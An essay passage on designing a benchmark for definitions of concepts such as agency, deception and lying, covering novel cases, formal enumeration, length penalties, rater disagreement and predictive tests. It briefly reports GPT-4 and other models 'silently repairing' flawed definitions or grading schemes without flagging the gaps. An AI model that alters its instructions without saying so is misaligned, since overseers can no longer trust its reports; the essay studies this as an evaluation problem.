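The simplest fix is to write variants that models have not seen. One good variant is a stone plug that a plumber carves to fit a pipe. Nobody thinks the plug is an agent, so the case rules out any definition that counts it as one because of the plumber's goal. It does not rule out the definition "Nothing is an agent", which also gives the right answer for the plug.

A second variant is a thermostat that learns to reverse its rule when somebody rewires the heater to cool the room. It is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition, whereas a plain thermostat is not. Neither is an agent under a definition that requires an agent to weigh what matters. The learning thermostat therefore shows how definitions differ, but the benchmark should not give or deduct marks for it because there is no agreed verdict.

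The case of a speaker who means to lie but says something true has a similar drawback. Sartre's version is well known, so the benchmark would need a new story, and people disagree about whether such a speaker has lied. The case works better as a test of deception because, under the standard definitions, a person who ends up with a true belief about something has not been deceived about it.

These examples suggest that the stranger a new case is, the less likely people are to agree about it. One way around this is to use pairs of ordinary cases that differ in a single respect. For example, two shop assistants tell customers, in the same words, that the shop closes at five, when it closes at six. One has read an old sign, and the other knows the right time but wants to go home early. A definition gets a mark only if it counts the second assistant as a deceiver and not the first. A definition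 that leaves out what the speaker believes will fail every pair of this kind.

The same method works for agency. A pebble rolls into a crab's burrow and happens to block it. In the next burrow, the crab blocks the entrance with a pebble and fetches a larger one whenever somebody widens the hole. A definition under which nothing is an agent classifies the first pebble correctly but not the crab.

If every agent in the benchmark were an animal and every non-agent an object, the definition "An agent is an animal" would classify every case correctly. Cooper and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in their 2025 dataset. The long objections written by the researchers were almost always strong, while those written by models were disproportionately weak, so a model could do well by recognising the style. A benchmark for agency should therefore include animals' reflexes as non-agents and some machines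 as agents, if people agree that any are.

New cases stay new only while they are secret. The LMCA data is not public, although researchers can ask for access. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the verdicts. A reasonable compromise would be to publish some of the cases each year and replace them with new ones.

### Running a definition

Somebody still has to work out what each definition implies about each case. This is hard because whoever proposes a vague definition can interpret it in whichever way gives the right answer. If an agent is "a system that steers outcomes towards a goal", it is unclear whether a river is an agent, and the proposer can check the usual verdict before deciding.

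In 1955, Carnap imagined a robot that receives a definition and a description of an individual, and answers whether the definition covers that individual. Allen's *Carnap's Robot Redux* shows how a language model can do this.

Allen (2023), in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, tried an early version of such a benchmark with GPT-4. He applied three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman" to 100 cases each from Wikidata, a public database that also supplied the expected answers. All six definitions gave the expected answer in 96 to 98 cases, so the test hardly distinguished between them.

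GPT-4's high score on one definition of "planet" is suspicious. The definition, which astronomers adopted in August 2006, requires a planet to orbit the Sun. Only eight planets do, so at least 42 of the 50 planets in Allen's sample should have failed, but GPT-4 rejected only one. It seems to have read "the Sun" as "a star". This is a sensible correction, but it means the score is for GPT-4's improved version of the definition, not the one the astronomers wrote.

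*One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) calls this "silent repair" and tests for it by giving models grading schemes in which some items fit no category and others fit two or more. A model silently repaired the scheme if it assigned such an item to a single category without reporting the problem. A benchmark could test its marker the same way, by giving it definitions with deliberate gaps and seeing whether it reports them.

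A safer method is to require definitions that a computer can apply without interpreting them. Suppose a speaker makes a statement to a listener. The statement may be true or false, the speaker may believe or disbelieve it, and the listener may end up believing it or not. That makes eight possible situations, and a program can apply each proposed definition of deception to all of them.

| Proposed definition | Situations it counts as deception, out of 8 | Does it count an honest mistake that the listener believes? |
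|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | 4 | Yes |
| The speaker disbelieves the statement | 4 | No |
| The statement is false and the listener believes it | 2 | Yes |
| The statement is false, the listener believes it and the speaker does not | 1 | No |

The last two definitions differ in only one of the eight situations, the honest mistake. Comparing them on one situation chosen at random would miss the difference 7 times out of 8. A program that checks every situation will find every case that separates two definitions, so nobody has to think of those cases first. Ten yes-or-no facts would make 1,024 situations, which a computer could still check quickly.

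The drawback is that whoever models a case partly determines the verdict. This model leaves out what the listener infers beyond the statement itself, so it cannot represent Mary's misleading truth about Valentino's illness. Evolution passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency only if the model treats each generation as a round. The benchmark would therefore have to choose its models before anyone submitted a definition. It could also include several models of each case and report whether the verdict differed between them. Definitions that depend on something hard to model, such as the function of a firefly's flash, would be at a disadvantage even if they were right.

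Definitions in ordinary language could at least be tested for consistency, which doesn't require agreed answers. The Conceptual Reasoning Index includes 567 such tests. In one type, a model must not assign a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. If a model's definition says that deception requires a false belief, the model should never assign a higher probability to someone having been deceived than to that person having a false belief. A model that fails such a test is not applying its own definition properly, but passing doesn't show that the definition is a good one, since even "Nothing is an agent" is consistent.

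### A penalty for length

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), the philosopher Timothy Williamson compares definitions that fit every example to overfitted curves in science. For any n measurements of one quantity against another, a polynomial curve of degree n − 1 can pass through all of them. But some measurements are usually wrong, and the curve fits those too. It will almost certainly miss the next measurement, and the curve that includes the new one may look quite different. Scientists guard against overfitting by preferring simpler curves that fit less closely.

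A definition with a separate clause for each awkward case is overfitted in the same way. This seems to have happened in the 50-round runs, where the definitions became more and more like lists even though Drucker and Mahowald had told the models not to merely list exceptions. A length penalty might work better than an instruction, because each new clause would lower the definition's score.

One way to set the penalty is to compare a definition with the list of answers it would replace. A list of n yes-or-no answers takes n bits. If each word of a definition is a choice among about 1,000 common words, it takes about 10 bits, which is more than the 6 bits needed to list the answers to the six stock cases. The average starting definition of 11 words then takes 110 bits, and the average final one of 95 words takes 950. By this standard, the 11-word definition summarizes the answers more economically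 than the list only if it gets more than 110 cases right.

This calculation is crude, and people could cheat by packing complexity into a technical term. For example, "An agent is anything agentic" is very short, but it leaves "agentic" undefined. Williamson mentions a mathematical version of this trick, which encodes several numbers as one so that a complicated curve appears to have only one adjustable parameter. So the benchmark should count the definitions of any technical terms as part of the length.

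The right penalty is also hard to set. If it is too light, lists will win, and if it is too heavy, a good definition with four necessary conditions will lose to a bad one with two. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, describes a proposal by Carl Shulman that might help. Developers would train AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving different weight to simplicity and to fitting the data. They would then see which system did best on questions with checkable answers and trust it on philosophical ones. The benchmark could base its penalty on the weight that system gives to simplicity. As Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about others.

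### Recording disagreement

A benchmark that gives each case a single right answer treats borderline cases as clear ones. If people in general are evenly divided about a case and five of them judge it, the chance that all five agree is 2 × (½)⁵ = 1/16, so about six of every 100 such cases would look clear by luck. With ten judges, the chance falls to about 1 in 500.

The benchmark could instead record the proportion p of people who say yes, and give each case a weight of |2p − 1|, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when people are evenly divided. In Turri and Turri's first experiment, 8 per cent of participants accused Jacob of lying after an honest mistake and 78 per cent after a would-be lie. The weights would be 0.84 and 0.56, so a definition of lying would lose more points for getting the honest mistake wrong. But when the researchers offered different answer options, most people denied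 that the would-be liar had lied. The benchmark should therefore record the results for each wording, and give little weight to any verdict that changes with the wording.

Asking people again after they have discussed a case would also help. Cooper and colleagues tried this with 52 of the arguments in their 2025 dataset. The raters first rated the arguments independently, then discussed them in meetings for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The most common causes of disagreement had been different readings of the texts and different standards for how much detail an objection needs. Three large disagreements remained, one of them about how convincing a thought experiment was.

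If people stop disagreeing about a test case once they notice that they read the story differently, the story needs rewriting. If they still disagree after settling every detail of the story, the case is probably borderline. A benchmark with only the final answers would hide this difference, which is a good reason to preserve the original ratings, as Cooper and colleagues did.

### Credit for new results

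Every repair so far still scores a definition by whether it agrees with people. A benchmark could also give a definition credit for results that nobody built into it. For agency, the natural test is predicting what a program will do. Researchers could train several programs to find cheese in mazes where it is always in the right-hand corner, so that some learn to look for cheese and others for right-hand corners. Each proposed definition comes with a method for deciding, from limited observations, what goal a program has, if any. The researchers would then move the cheese and check which method predicted where each program would go.

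Neither the definition "Nothing is an agent" nor a list of verdicts predicts anything about a new maze, so neither would get credit. The test also stays useful if the researchers publish it, because they can train more programs.

A similar test is possible for deception, although it is hard to label what models do. Correct information should usually end an honest mistake but not a lie. Researchers could use each definition to sort a model's false statements into deception and error, then give the model the correct information and count how many of each persist. The test would need many statements, because a mistaken speaker might stubbornly reject the correction and a liar might stop after realising that somebody has noticed.

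The benchmark could not judge definitions by prediction alone. A complete physical simulation of a program would predict its movements perfectly, but we would learn nothing about agency from it. The benchmark would still need some cases to check that a useful definition captures the intended concept.

Theorems are another kind of new result, but every definition has endless trivial consequences, so credit should go only to theorems that somebody had a reason to want. Formal checkers confirmed AI results in mathematics in 2026, but a reply to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* points out that philosophy has nothing remotely like the formal systems that make such checks possible.

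### When the usual verdict is wrong

The most serious objection is that a benchmark would reward agreement with what people think now. A benchmark for definitions of "fish" written by sailors would have listed the whale as a fish, and the zoologists' definition would have lost marks for its main improvement. A 2005 benchmark for definitions of "planet" would have included Pluto, and the definition astronomers adopted a year later would have lost a mark for excluding it. When Allen reviewed the 18 errors in his own experiment, he decided that the database was wrong in 12 of them.

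Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, warns of "fool's counterexamples", by analogy with fool's gold. He thinks people judge many examples by rules of thumb that are usually reliable but sometimes fail. If everyone uses the same rule, everyone will make the same mistake, so adding raters or choosing more careful ones won't expose it. Rejecting a theory after one apparent counterexample is therefore dangerous, because a single shared mistake can permanently eliminate the right theory.

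The more cases a benchmark has, the more likely it is that at least one verdict is wrong. Suppose it has 20 cases and each verdict has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. It is therefore more likely than not that the true definition would fall short of a perfect score and that any definition with a perfect score would be wrong about at least one case. For this reason, the benchmark should never require a perfect score. If a short definition agrees with 19 verdicts and contradicts the twentieth, there is some reason to re-examine the twentieth.

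However, someone who proposes a bad definition could also say that its errors are discoveries. The zoologists could justify their definition with evidence that did not depend on how anyone used the word "fish". Whales breathe air, have warm blood and suckle their young, so classing them with mammals lets us predict a great deal about their anatomy that we would get wrong if we classed them with fish. A definition that contradicts a firm verdict should likewise need other evidence in its favor, such as good results on the tests of prediction.

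The benchmark could also allow appeals, in which a model argues that a verdict is mistaken and experts rate the argument. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the idea that arguments are easier to evaluate than conclusions, and their trial gives this some support. After discussion, raters largely agreed about the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog similarly suggests that philosophers should grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning and not on whether they reach the graders' preferred answers.

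Bentham's Bulldog would then have the best systems grade the next generation, which would make appeals much cheaper. But a grader as lenient as Opus 4.5, which accepted nearly twice as many counterexamples as people did, would uphold too many appeals. Human graders may uphold too few, because they may share the mistaken intuition that an appeal challenges. That weakness may matter more in future if AI systems face philosophical questions that humans cannot answer for them, as Carlsmith expects in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

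An objection to labeling evolution a non-agent would be worth considering, because antibiotic resistance shows that treating selection as an agent sometimes improves predictions. There is no such evidence for treating the rock as an agent.
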